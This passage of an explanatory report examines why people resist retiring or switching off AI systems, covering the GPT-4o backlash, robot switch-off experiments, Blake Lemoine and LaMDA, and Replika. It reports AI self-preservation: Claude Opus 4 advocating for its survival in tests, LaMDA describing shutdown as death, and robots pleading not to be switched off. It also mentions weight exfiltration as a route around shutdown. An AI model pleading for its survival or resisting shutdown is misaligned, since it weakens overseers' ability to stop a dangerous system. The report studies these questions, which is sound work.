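# User attachment and opposition to retiring or switching off AI models

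## What it means to switch off an AI model, and how users can resist

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and, without advance notice, removed its older models from the ChatGPT app, including GPT-4o, which had been the default for most users. Users were so angry that the next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on Reddit to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). By 12 August, all paying users had it back.

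People have objected in similar ways to changes in other chatbots, and even to switching off robots in laboratories. Their objections bear on a common claim in arguments about AI risk, that if an AI system turned out to be dangerous, somebody could simply unplug it. This assumes that whoever controls the system will be willing to switch it off quickly. Users who love a system or depend on it may weaken that willingness. A social obstacle to shutdown is anything people do or feel that makes those in charge slower or less willing to switch a system off.

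The August episode doesn't show how big an obstacle user opposition can be, because nobody at OpenAI had to weigh users' feelings against a catastrophe. Willison notes that one of the company's stated aims was to remove a confusing menu of models, and OpenAI could always restore the menu.

### What there is to switch off

A model is a program that takes in text, images or sound and produces a reply. Models differ largely in their weights, the very long lists of numbers produced by training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how developers should release models, describes the weights as capturing what the model has learned. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who has the files and suitable computers can run the model. The files remain usable even if nobody runs it.

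Hardly any ChatGPT users have ever had a copy of the model's weights, because OpenAI keeps them to itself and offers a hosted service. Users send messages to a data centre, where the model runs, and receive its replies. GPT-4o was available this way through the ChatGPT app and through the API, which lets other companies' software use a model. In August 2025 OpenAI removed it only from the app. Willison guessed that a small, determined group of users might move to third-party chat programs that ran on the API.

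The developer can therefore end a hosted service at will, and users cannot keep it running. Governments can also force a developer to cut off access. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to block all foreign nationals from using two of its newest models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

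Developers cannot switch off open-weight models everywhere, because they publish the weights for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such a release irreversible because no one can recall the copies. If the developer stops offering the model on its own servers, other people can still run it on theirs. Users have little reason to protest, since no single company can take the model away.

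### Five different acts

Users talk of a company "killing" a model. The word covers five acts, which take away very different amounts.

With feature removal, the company takes away one behaviour but keeps the system running. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated GPT-4o in late April 2025 and reverted the update within days because the new version was too ready to agree with users. This removed at least some of the flattery, and GPT-4o remained in service. A company can reverse a change like this for as long as it keeps the earlier version. Routing, in which the service automatically passes a conversation to a different model from the one the user chose, has a similar effect. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that the head of ChatGPT confirmed this practice in September 2025 for conversations on sensitive or emotional topics. A user could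 select GPT-4o and get an answer from another model partway through a conversation about a bereavement.

Retirement from an app is the planned withdrawal of a model from a consumer product. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and again on 13 February 2026. After the second retirement, business, enterprise and education customers could still use the model inside Custom GPTs, tailored versions of the chatbot, until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Users kept their old conversations, but newer models answered in them. Reversing this kind of retirement requires a decision and some computing capacity, and OpenAI did this within days in 2025.

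Withdrawing a model from the API has wider effects, because it also cuts off every outside product that runs on the model. Companies tend to do this slowly. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but may move faster if safety or compliance concerns require it. It has set 14 January 2027 as the API shutdown date for the August and November 2024 snapshots (fixed, dated versions) of GPT-4o. Some developers may be able to keep using them after that date by paying for dedicated capacity.

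Saying that GPT-4o is "still available in the API" can mislead, because the version people used in ChatGPT during 2025 was later than either snapshot. OpenAI offered that version in the API as chatgpt-4o-latest but removed it on 17 February 2026, four days after retiring it from the app. Wu points out that OpenAI has provided no dated snapshot of it. A user who looked for an old companion through the API in March 2026 would have found only earlier versions of GPT-4o.

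The word "deprecation" is also ambiguous. In OpenAI's developer documentation, a deprecated model still works but has an announced end date. Altman and most people who wrote about the events of August 2025 used the word to mean the removal itself.

Deleting every copy of a model's weights is the one step that can't be undone, and neither kind of retirement requires it. In Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as it exists, so that it could make them available again. Retired Claude models are therefore in storage. Users who mourn one as dead are mistaken about its files, though they may be right in some other sense.

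An emergency shutdown means switching a system off quickly because people think it is dangerous. It works much like a retirement, in that the servers stop responding to requests but the weights are kept unless someone decides to delete them. The June 2026 suspension was as fast as an emergency shutdown, although Anthropic disputes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the reported weakness in the model's safeguards had exposed any unusual danger. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, less than three weeks after the order.

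It is debatable whether a company should keep a model's weights in a real emergency. Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, imagines that a Claude model already in public use is discovered to be extremely capable at constructing biological weapons. Anthropic must then be able to shut the model down quickly. If the danger is severe enough, he argues, keeping the weights may also be reckless, because thieves could steal them or an AI system could copy them out, and so Anthropic should not have promised to keep them. A reader replied under the essay that the company could hold the weights offline in a maximum-security facility, let safety researchers study them there, and set a date for deletion. That would lower the risk of theft without removing it. A promise never to delete a model may soften users' opposition to ordinary retirements, but a company might have to break that promise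 in the worst case.

### Why people object, and what they can do about it

The August protest took place on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the protest, which two researchers coded by hand. About 27 per cent of the posts expressed a personal bond with the model, about 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other tasks, and 6 per cent did both. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show how committed protesters explained themselves but are weak evidence about ChatGPT users in general.

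Much of what users wrote reflects anthropomorphism, the tendency to credit a machine with human-like mental states or a social role. One user, for example, complained that with 4o gone, ChatGPT had "lost ALL its soul". Many people talk about their cars this way but aren't upset to sell them. Attachment is a stronger response, an emotional bond with a particular system that makes losing it feel like losing someone. One user, who had a companion named Rui, wrote that without 4o "he's not Rui".

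Instrumental dependency is reliance on a particular system for work or daily tasks. A user who ran a creative business with GPT-4o as a "partner" called its removal without notice a huge blow to that business. Users can depend on a model in this way without thinking of it as a person. Altman's explanation of the backlash included both attachment and dependency. In a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, he said people's attachment to specific models was "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology, and that suddenly withdrawing models people needed in their workflows was a mistake. OpenAI (2026) later said, similarly, that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their creative work to another model and some had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

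The two motives call for different responses. An equally good replacement and time to adapt to it should satisfy most people who depend on a model for work. They may do nothing for Rui's friend, to whom even a more capable model would be a stranger.

Reactance, a concept that the psychologist Jack Brehm set out in 1966, is the urge to resist when people feel that someone is taking a freedom away from them. One user told OpenAI, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," and called it a basic right. People can feel reactance without loving or needing a model, so someone who seldom chose GPT-4o may still resent losing the choice. Earlier research on software updates, which Lai reviews, suggests that people resist less when a change is optional and the settings are clear. A developer can retire a model this way, but an emergency shutdown has to be sudden and compulsory. The shutdowns that matter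 most for safety are therefore also the most likely to provoke reactance.

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in 1970 that people can leave a worsening service, which he called exit, or stay and protest, which he called voice. ChatGPT users did both in August 2025, when some cancelled their subscriptions and others pleaded on Reddit for GPT-4o's return, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*.

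Lai argues that leaving for a competitor was a poor option for attached users, who saw their companion as existing only on OpenAI's platform, so all they could do was protest. Lai's evidence is that few of the posts talk about moving to another service. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who had already left for a competitor had less reason to keep posting under #keep4o. Wu makes a related argument that other models exist, but the practices a person has built up around one model over months may not transfer to the next.

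Exit and voice also put different kinds of pressure on a company. A customer who cancels costs the company money but does nothing to keep the model running, and if the model were dangerous, the cancellation would be harmless or even welcome. Users who complain are trying to change the decision itself, and their complaints carry more weight when the company believes they will otherwise leave.

### When the system has a part in it

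All of this opposition starts with the users. AI persuasion, in which a system itself argues or appeals to be kept running, is a separate problem with separate remedies. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 advocated for its continued existence in fictional test scenarios that confronted it with being taken offline and replaced. A developer can try to train a model to accept replacement more calmly, but such training would not reduce opposition from a customer whose business has just lost its favourite tool.

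A rough way to tell them apart is to ask whether the person would still object if the system had never produced any text about its own fate. The creative business clearly would. Other cases are less clear. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports one critic's view that the campaign to save GPT-4o resulted from the model catering to people's preferences so well that it led them to resist its retirement. Shortly before the August removal, OpenAI had conceded that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency in users.

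The critic has a point, but it holds even if the model never pleads to stay on and has no aim of surviving. When makers withdraw any product they have tuned to please users, some users will defend it. This still counts as user opposition, though the system's design helped to produce it. From the outside, it would be hard to distinguish from opposition produced by a system that really was cultivating allies.

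Anthropic interviews models before retiring them. Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave generally neutral answers about its own retirement and made no case for its survival, but its requests included more support for users who had come to value particular models. These users are the people most likely to argue against a model's retirement. Anthropic then published a page of guidance for them.

### Four questions for each case

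Cases as different as a laboratory robot and a commercial chatbot can be compared by asking the same four questions about each: what the people in charge intended to switch off, who objected, what leverage the objectors had, and what happened.

In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its consumer app but kept it available through the API. The users who objected included paying subscribers, who could put pressure on the company by cancelling and by complaining in a very public forum where its chief executive was answering questions. OpenAI restored the model for paying users.

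Users' influence over a decision to retire a model is easy to overestimate. Their distress makes news whether or not it affects the decision, and a company may reverse itself after a protest for reasons of its own. The case of GPT-4o leaves less doubt than usual. Both Altman at the time and OpenAI five months later said the company had brought the model back because of what users told it.

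## Robots that people hesitated to switch off, 2007–2024

Laboratory experiments are easier to interpret than company decisions because researchers choose who controls the switch and can time how long that person takes to use it. Several groups have run such experiments with robots.

### Robots that pleaded

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues tested whether people find it harder to switch off a robot that seems intelligent and agreeable. They used the iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a cat's face that could talk and change its expression. Each participant spent eight minutes playing Mastermind, a code-guessing game, with the robot as a teammate. The robot suggested good moves to some participants and poor moves to others. The researchers also varied its manners, so that it either asked politely to make a suggestion or insisted that it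 was its turn. Participants had read beforehand that they would have to switch the robot off at the end, and that this would permanently erase its memory and personality.

The experimenter, who controlled the robot from another room, gave the order over a walkie-talkie. The robot immediately began to plead, saying things like "You are not going to switch me off are you?" The participant had to turn a dial to switch it off, and the robot's speech slowed as the dial turned. Some people argued with it. KAZU (2013), a public radio station, quoted Bartneck as recalling that participants told the robot "I really have to do it now, I'm sorry!" and then still didn't do it.

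Of the 49 participants, 38 provided usable data, and all of them switched the robot off. They took an average of 34.5 seconds when the robot was intelligent and agreeable, 17.7 seconds when it was only agreeable, 15.3 seconds when it was only intelligent, and 11.8 seconds when it was neither. According to Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots*, an observing scientist forced participants to switch the robot off. In the paper's account, the experimenter gave the instruction but did not press anyone further, and would have let them leave the robot on.

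These times are less reliable than their frequent retelling suggests. Each of the four groups had only eight or eleven people, and Bartneck and colleagues urged "great care" in reading the results. Times in the slowest group varied so widely that a few very hesitant people could have raised the average a lot. Timing also began when the experimenter gave the instruction, so it included periods when the robot was talking and a polite person might have waited for it to finish.

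The bigger problem is that the robot pleaded with everyone. Pleading is a crude form of AI persuasion, and without a silent robot for comparison, nobody can tell how long these people would have hesitated if the robot had not pleaded.

### What is left when the robot stays silent

*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) compared sociable and purely functional behaviour in a robot. Participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. With half of them, the robot joked, talked about its birthday and claimed to have once eaten a pizza as big as itself. With the other half, it only recorded the answers and moved on.

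A voice over a loudspeaker then told each participant, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot," an option nobody had mentioned before. For 43 of the 85 people in the final sample, the robot cried out, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared. It stayed silent for the other 42.

Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the robot's plea left it on, compared with one of the 42 with a silent robot. Of the 14 who left it on, eight felt sorry for the robot because it had expressed fear, and six didn't want to act against its will. A few others said that they had been free to choose, or that they were afraid of doing something wrong.

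The silent groups are the most relevant to opposition that starts with the users. After ten minutes of jokes and confidences with the sociable robot, people took 5.1 seconds on average to try to switch it off, compared with 4.3 seconds for the businesslike one, a difference well within chance. Even those four or five seconds may not reflect reluctance, since participants had to take in an unexpected offer and remember how the button worked. In its report on the earlier experiment, KAZU asked how long people take to switch off a stereo. Horstmann and colleagues didn't time a comparison like that, but they suggest doing so.

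One of the 42 people refused, but the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the true refusal rate runs up to about 13 per cent. If the rate were that high among users of a popular chatbot, a great many people would refuse.

When the robot did plead, people who had met the businesslike robot took an average of 14.4 seconds to switch it off, compared with 6.2 seconds for those who had met the sociable one. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the emotional outburst clashed with people's impression of the businesslike robot, and that they needed time to make sense of it. If so, much of the delay was puzzlement rather than affection. However, the averages exclude everyone who never tried to switch the robot off, so they leave out the people whom the plea moved most.

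Participants liked the sociable version of the robot more, and those who liked the robot more tended to feel more stress after the decision. But liking it didn't make them slower to switch it off.

*It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025) found something similar with a machine that never spoke. Forty students sorted screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm leaned over and appeared to take an interest. A researcher then asked them to press its power switch to "prevent overheating". For half the students, the motors cut out at once and the arm collapsed, as such robots normally do. Seventeen of these 20 described this negatively, using words such as "dying" or "lifeless". For the other half, the arm slowly folded itself up before the motors stopped, and only three of 20 described it negatively.

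This is strong evidence that people will see a death in almost anything that moves, but weak evidence that they will resist causing one. Oberlender and Erel studied how people interpreted the movement, not how long they took to press the switch, and the collapse that upset people came after they had pressed it. Seeing the collapse might make someone slower to press the switch next time. Changing the way the arm came to rest removed most of the talk of death, which suggests a simple remedy.

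### When someone in charge says it is all right

In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) told 106 students in Hungary to switch Nao off after finishing a task with it. This was a direct order, whereas Horstmann's participants were only offered the chance to switch the robot off and could decline without disobeying anyone. As each student was about to switch Nao off, it said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark."

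Thirty-five of the students, or 33 per cent, stopped. Őrsi and colleagues count them as having complied with the robot's request and note that the figure is close to Horstmann's 30 per cent. But the 35 include people who only told the experimenter, who was behind a partition in the same room, that they didn't know what to do. The experimenter then assured them that switching Nao off was safe and wouldn't harm it. According to the paper's description of the procedure, everybody then switched it off. The result could therefore be evidence that robots can persuade people to disobey orders, or that a sentence of reassurance is enough to get people to follow them. The second reading seems closer to what happened, although it depends on a brief remark in the paper's method description.

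Some students had worked with the robot as equals, some had supervised it and some had only talked to it. The share who stopped was about the same in all three groups, at 28 to 36 per cent. Supervisors who rejected the plea did so faster than the other students, and those who gave in took longer. This is mildly encouraging, because people who shut down AI systems as part of their job will usually be in a position more like the supervisor's.

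People also obeyed instructions despite their scruples in two harsher experiments that Horstmann and colleagues describe. One repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience study, in which an experimenter tells participants to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks, but used a robot as the learner. The participants felt compassion for the robot and were visibly uncomfortable, but all of them went to the maximum voltage. In the other experiment, everyone told to smash a small robot with a hammer did so, and most giggled or laughed as they struck it.

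### Ten minutes with a stranger

Horstmann's experiment assigned people to robots at random, so it gives good evidence that the plea itself caused people to leave the robot on. It gives much weaker evidence about attachment. Ten minutes is too short to form the kind of bond that the #keep4o protesters described, and the finding that brief friendliness caused no delay can't be generalized to a companion someone has talked to every night for a year.

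The stakes were also low. Leaving the robot on harmed nobody, so a participant who felt a little sorry for it had no reason to overrule the feeling. A real danger would give people a reason, and they might then switch the robot off without hesitating. But they might hesitate more if the danger were disputed and they had a lot to lose by switching it off. These experiments can't show which effect would be stronger, because they varied neither the danger nor the potential loss. Participants also knew they were in a study, and some may have guessed that the plea was a test.

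Comparable experiments with chatbots are hard to find. Lai notes that there is still little empirical work on losing an AI companion, and that most of it covers dedicated companion apps, such as Soulmate, which closed in 2023, and social robots that their makers shut down. Unlike participants in the robot experiments, chatbot users don't control whether the model is switched off. Owners of discontinued robots were in much the same position, and many had lived with their robots for years.

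### Robots whose makers stopped supporting them

People mourn robots in public. *Death of a Robot* (Carter, Reig and colleagues, 2020) compared tweets about dead celebrities and cats with tweets about robots that had stopped operating, including NASA's Mars rover Opportunity and the home robots Jibo and Kuri. Most tweets about Opportunity addressed the rover as "you" or called it "he" or "she". But people used "R.I.P." almost entirely for humans and animals, which suggests that they still distinguished robots from living things.

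Mourning of this kind isn't opposition to a shutdown, because there was no decision left to reverse. People tweeted about Opportunity after NASA had lost contact with it. Vandals destroyed hitchBOT, a talking robot that travelled by hitchhiking, and Fraser, Zeller and colleagues (2019) found in *How do we feel when a robot dies?* that Twitter users saw its destruction as morally wrong.

Sony launched the robot dog Aibo in 1999, stopped producing it in 2006 and stopped repairing it in 2014. The original Aibo didn't rely on a company server, so each dog kept working until a part wore out. Owners then turned to A-Fun, a repair business with former Sony engineers on its staff, which took spare parts from dogs that were beyond repair. Before the engineers dismantled these dogs, priests at Kofukuji, a Buddhist temple east of Tokyo, held funerals for them. The ceremonies attracted reporters from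 around the world, but they were more a part of how owners managed without Sony than a protest against it. Sony launched a new Aibo in 2018 but did not resume repairs of the old dogs.

Other companies have since built services around this grief. Oberlender and Erel describe interviews by Waki Kamino and colleagues with robot owners and with sales and repair companies. Owners called repairs "treatment" and "hospitalization", and companies responded by giving regular updates on a robot's progress and holding funerals for robots they couldn't fix. None of this requires a company to keep a product going, and a dignified ending may make it easier to stop.

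Jibo's owners had fewer options, because their robot depended on the company's servers. The company's business collapsed, and in 2019 the robot itself told owners that the servers would shut down. One owner, a woman named White, had been planning with her husband to move Jibo into an empty guest bedroom. "My heart broke," she said in Inquirer Technology's *Be wary of robot emotions; 'simulated love is never love'*, comparing Jibo to an annoying dog you discover you loved all along. Hers is only one story, but it suggests that companies would have difficulty predicting a backlash from how much people use a product, because the Whites would have looked like customers who were losing interest until the announcement.

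Embodied, the maker of a children's companion robot called Moxie, ran out of money in December 2024 after a funding round fell through. Moxie needed the company's cloud service to hold conversations, so parents had to explain to young children that their friend would soon stop talking. Their distress was widely reported, but Embodied could not pay for the servers. Cancellations and bad publicity could put little pressure on the company because it was already closing.

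Grief does not appear to have reversed the company's decision in any of these three cases, but it did motivate people to keep the machines running by other means. For Moxie, they used OpenMoxie, software that lets owners replace Embodied's service with their own server. Former members of Embodied's technical team worked on it, and the company supported the idea. This harms nobody when a product is shut down because the business failed. But if Embodied had closed its servers because the robot was dangerous, installing OpenMoxie would have undone the shutdown in each home.

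## Blake Lemoine and LaMDA at Google, 2022

The owners of Jibo and Moxie had no part in the decision to end their robots' service, but an employee of the developer is better placed to interfere. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a software engineer at Google, came to believe that the company's unreleased chatbot LaMDA was a person, and he lost his job for acting on that belief.

### The chatbot and its tester

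LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications, was a family of models that Google built for conversation. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) explain in *LaMDA* how it worked. Google first trained the model to predict the next piece of text in 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web pages. Paid raters then judged whether its replies were sensible, specific and interesting. They were told to call a reply interesting if it was likely to "catch someone's attention" or "arouse their curiosity". Google used their judgements to train the model further. When somebody typed a message, the system generated several replies, filtered out those it scored as unsafe and sent the one that scored highest for quality. A few lines of opening dialogue could also give LaMDA a role, which it then kept up fairly well.

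Lemoine worked in Google's Responsible AI group. His job was to check LaMDA for bias on subjects such as gender, ethnicity and religion, according to TechTarget's *Ex-Google engineer Blake Lemoine discusses sentient AI*. He describes himself as a Christian mystic priest and carried on some of his conversations with LaMDA about religion out of personal interest. "And then one day it told me it had a soul," he said in Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient' thinks a chatbot has a soul* (2022).

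### From memo to dismissal

Lemoine was testing the chatbot LaMDA by late 2021, according to MyNorthwest's *Dori* (2022). He and an unnamed collaborator later argued in a confidential internal memo that LaMDA might be sentient (able to feel). The memo included a long interview with the chatbot. Google reviewed and rejected the claim, and Lemoine says one vice president laughed at him.

In early June 2022 Google put Lemoine on paid leave and cut him off from his work account. The Washington Post told his story on Saturday 11 June, and he published his interview with LaMDA on his Medium blog. The Post's story already described the suspension, though some outlets reported that Google had suspended him for going public. According to Kahn (2022), *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, Google said it suspended him because he had leaked confidential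 information, tried to hire a lawyer for the chatbot and talked to members of the House Judiciary Committee about Google's allegedly unethical activities.

Google dismissed Lemoine on 22 July, and he announced it within hours while recording a podcast, as Kantrowitz (2022) reported in *Google Fires Blake Lemoine, Engineer Who Called Its AI Sentient*. The company's statement, which 1News carried in *Google axes software engineer claiming AI chatbot is sentient* (2022), accused him of persistently violating employment and data security policies. It did not give his belief that LaMDA was sentient as a reason for firing him.

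### What LaMDA produced about being turned off

In the published interview, Lemoine asked LaMDA what it was afraid of. The reply, which Curtis and Savulescu quote, mentioned "a very deep fear of being turned off". Lemoine asked whether that would be something like death, and LaMDA answered, "It would be exactly like death for me."

LaMDA was the first to mention being turned off, but Lemoine's opening question assumed that it had fears, and he introduced the comparison with death. Similarly, according to Dazed, he told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether this was true. It replied, "Absolutely."

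A Google spokeswoman said that LaMDA tends to follow along with leading questions. That fits how Google built it, since a few lines of dialogue were enough to give it a role, and Lemoine's questions suited the role of a frightened person. A reply such as "I'm a program and have no fears" would have been sensible, but raters looking for interesting replies would probably have preferred one that expressed fear. An obvious check is to ask LaMDA questions that assume the opposite of what Lemoine's did and see whether it goes along with those too.

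Lemoine and his collaborator assembled the text from nine conversations over two days, cutting tangents and reordering some exchanges, according to Business Insider's *The transcript used as evidence that a Google AI was sentient*. They wanted it to be "enjoyable to read". In an introductory note quoted by Futurism, they said they had edited their own prompts but never LaMDA's replies. Although they were open about the editing, it weakens the evidence, because a sceptic who suspects leading questions needs to see the questions as Lemoine typed them.

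LaMDA's own words helped to convince Lemoine, so AI persuasion played a part in his case. *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (2025) describes how each side of the conversation reinforced the other. For example, LaMDA produced a line about liking and trusting him, and he promised to do everything he could to make sure that others treated it well. Without LaMDA's text about its feelings or its fate, he would probably have had nothing to object to. But researchers had scripted the robots' pleas in the laboratory, whereas Lemoine's own questions helped to shape LaMDA's plea. Nothing in the episode shows that LaMDA was trying to recruit him.

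LaMDA's words alone did not persuade most people that it was sentient. Google said that hundreds of researchers and engineers had conversed with LaMDA, and that it knew of nobody else who had made claims as sweeping as Lemoine's. Lemoine gave a slightly different account, telling TechTarget that his collaborator saw even more going on inside some earlier language models than he did.

Lemoine had also become attached to LaMDA. He said that it remembered him between conversations and made plans with him, and that their last conversation was the fourth in a series of guided meditation lessons. While on leave he could no longer use it, so he wrote "I miss you" to it on his blog.

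### Consent and a lawyer

In one of his Medium posts, Lemoine listed what he said LaMDA wanted. According to The Spectator Australia, the main requests were that Google ask for its consent before running further tests, acknowledge it as an employee rather than property, consider its wellbeing and give it "head pats" when it did well. They did not include a promise never to switch it off.

Lemoine pressed hardest for developers to ask for LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it. He told TechTarget that after LaMDA said it wanted this, he asked before each of his own experiments, in a conversation of 15 to 30 seconds. LaMDA agreed every time and hesitated only once, before an experiment on whether emotional manipulation could get it to do things it wasn't supposed to do. Lemoine said the manipulation worked.

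Asking for LaMDA's consent looks like an easy precaution. If LaMDA felt nothing, Google would lose half a minute per experiment. But Lemoine's own result suggests that the consent meant little, because a tester who could manipulate LaMDA into breaking its rules could presumably also manipulate it into saying yes. It also isn't clear who would be consenting. The memo describes LaMDA as a system that generates a different persona in each conversation, so one persona might agree to a test that another would refuse.

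If Google had also adopted Lemoine's rule that LaMDA must consent to experiments, the first refusal would have forced it to either override LaMDA, making the rule meaningless, or give up a test that might have revealed a danger. Lemoine's proposal concerned experiments, but it is hard to see why someone who thought consent necessary for a bias test would think it unnecessary for a shutdown. LaMDA's responses in the transcript had already described a fear of being turned off.

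Accounts differ on who hired a lawyer for LaMDA. WIRED had reported that Lemoine did. *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022) reports that he told the magazine this was "factually incorrect". Lemoine, who called himself "just the catalyst", said that LaMDA asked him to find an attorney, that he invited one to his house, and that LaMDA "chose to retain his services" after a conversation.

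Lemoine also said that Google sent a cease-and-desist letter once the attorney began making filings on LaMDA's behalf. Google denied this to WIRED. Lemoine later told Futurism that the attorney was a "small-time civil rights attorney" who had backed off because major firms threatened him and he feared losing his licence. The attorney wasn't giving interviews, so Lemoine is the only source for these details.

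Lemoine's distinction between hiring a lawyer and introducing one matters less than it might seem, because LaMDA could not have found an attorney, invited him in or opened a chat window for him. Even by his own account, Lemoine, then a Google employee, arranged for an outsider to talk to an unreleased system at his home, when Google did not accept that the system had any interests to represent.

### Google's answer, and the question of a procedure

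Google called Lemoine's claims "wholly unfounded" and said LaMDA had been through 11 distinct reviews. Its spokespeople said a team including ethicists and technologists had examined his evidence and found that it did not support his claims.

Most researchers who commented rejected Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient, as Google had. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, called the idea "nonsense on stilts". He argued that language models predict patterns in human writing, so a model trained on human dialogue will produce convincing talk about feelings whether or not it has any. He compared Lemoine's impression to seeing a face in the moon.

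This is a strong objection to Lemoine's evidence. If LaMDA would produce the same sentences with or without feelings, those sentences can't show whether it has them. But the objection doesn't prove that LaMDA had no feelings. Shardlow and Przybyła (2022), in *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, tried to show this from the model's design. They examined the Transformer, the type of network used in LaMDA and most similar models, using integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the way a system's parts act on one another as a whole. They concluded that such a model cannot be conscious, and that LaMDA had no special feature that set it apart from comparable models. Their argument depends on the theory, which many researchers dispute.

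Lemoine gave different accounts of how sure he was. Shardlow and Przybyła quote him as saying that his opinions about LaMDA's personhood rested on his religious beliefs, because no scientific framework existed and Google wouldn't let his side build one. He told TechTarget that LaMDA's sentience was a working hypothesis that he had tried to falsify. He wanted Google to study LaMDA with tools from psychology and cognitive science. He says that when he asked the head of Google's Responsible Innovation team what evidence would convince her, she replied, "Nothing. Programs can't be sentient."

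Lemoine is the only source for that exchange, but the question it raises remains even if he was wrong about LaMDA. Some philosophers thought it should be studied systematically. Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, begins with the Lemoine affair, then reviews the possible evidence on each side, giving more space to the reasons against consciousness in current models. Curtis and Savulescu argue that nothing in principle prevents a machine from having moral status.

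A company can follow such a procedure without giving the system a veto. It could state in advance what evidence would count, who would judge it and what would happen to tests or shutdowns in the meantime. Some developers have since adopted policies on model welfare. Google's reviews may have been thorough, but Lemoine came to believe that no evidence could have persuaded the company. An employee who believes that has little reason to keep his objections internal. But a better procedure might not have satisfied him. YES! Magazine's *How Do We Meet the AI Moment?* (2023) reports that he had once gone to a military prison rather than continue to support American operations in Iraq.

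### Was there anything to switch off?

Neither Google's public statements nor the news coverage of June and July 2022 mentions a plan to switch LaMDA off. Google could have had a private plan, but Lemoine would have had good reason to publicise it if he had known. In the transcript, the fear of being turned off comes up in answer to a general question about fears, not in response to an announcement. When Google dismissed Lemoine, it said it would continue developing language models, and Bove (2023) reported that by March 2023 LaMDA was the basis for Google's new chatbots. Google later replaced LaMDA with another model, PaLM, in its Bard chatbot, which was closer to a retirement than anything the company is known to have proposed in 2022.

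The episode is weak evidence about opposition to shutdown, although people often remember it for LaMDA's line about death. One engineer objected to Google's treatment of LaMDA, as did his collaborator to an uncertain extent. Their leverage came from inside knowledge and public attention. Google refused to seek LaMDA's consent and removed Lemoine. He claims that his data made the company "pump the brakes" on development even more than before, and that the argument inside Google was fiercer than the one outside. If that is true, he slowed a system's development rather than keeping a dangerous system running.

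### What an insider can obstruct

Unlike a customer, Lemoine could attach conditions to the safety tests he ran, take up reviewers' time, show the system to a lawyer and approach legislators with first-hand knowledge. Any of these actions could delay a shutdown if managers felt they had to settle the dispute first.

Lemoine could not have kept LaMDA running. He told NPR that he had never had access to the parts of the system that would show what was happening inside it, and no report suggests that he tried to copy the weights or interfere with the servers. An engineer who operated those servers, by contrast, could copy the weights before a shutdown or ignore the order to shut the model down.

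An employee can also lose power quickly. Google ended Lemoine's access at the start, about six weeks before it dismissed him. Cutting off access works well against one dissenter whom colleagues think mistaken. It would work much less well if many of the people needed to run the system agreed with him, because the company would have to lock out the staff it needed to carry out the shutdown. The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had itself dismissed in 2021, expected such beliefs to spread: "If one person perceives consciousness today, then more will tomorrow."

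Developers can't solve this by silencing employees, because the next engineer to approach Congress may be warning that a system is dangerous and that the company refuses to switch it off. They can, however, let an engineer argue in public that a model is a person while ensuring that no engineer has sole control of its servers.

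## Replika's feature removal and the closure of Soulmate, 2023

Lemoine objected from inside the company that controlled the system. Replika's users had no such access, but many of them were paying customers. Replika is a companion app: its maker, the San Francisco company Luka, offers the chatbot as a friend or partner rather than as a tool for tasks. Users design an avatar, name it and, if they subscribe, choose a relationship such as spouse or mentor. In early 2023 Replika had 2 million users by the company's own count, and 250,000 of them paid, according to the Reuters reporter Tong, in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*

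In February 2023, Luka stopped Replika companions from engaging in erotic roleplay, without warning users. Seven weeks later, it restored the feature for everyone who had joined before February. The companions kept chatting under the same names throughout, but many users reacted as if they had lost someone.

### What Italy ordered and what Luka chose

On 2 February Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order against Luka. Press reports had described tests in which the app gave children wholly unsuitable replies. The authority found that anyone could open an account by entering a name, email address and gender, and that the app did not block users who then declared that they were under age. It also noted app store reviews that complained of sexual content.

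The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) required Luka to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy immediately and to report within 20 days what it had done. A chatbot can't answer a message without processing it, so the order amounted to a ban in Italy, and Luka blocked access from there. The order did not require Luka to change the chatbot's replies, in Italy or anywhere else.

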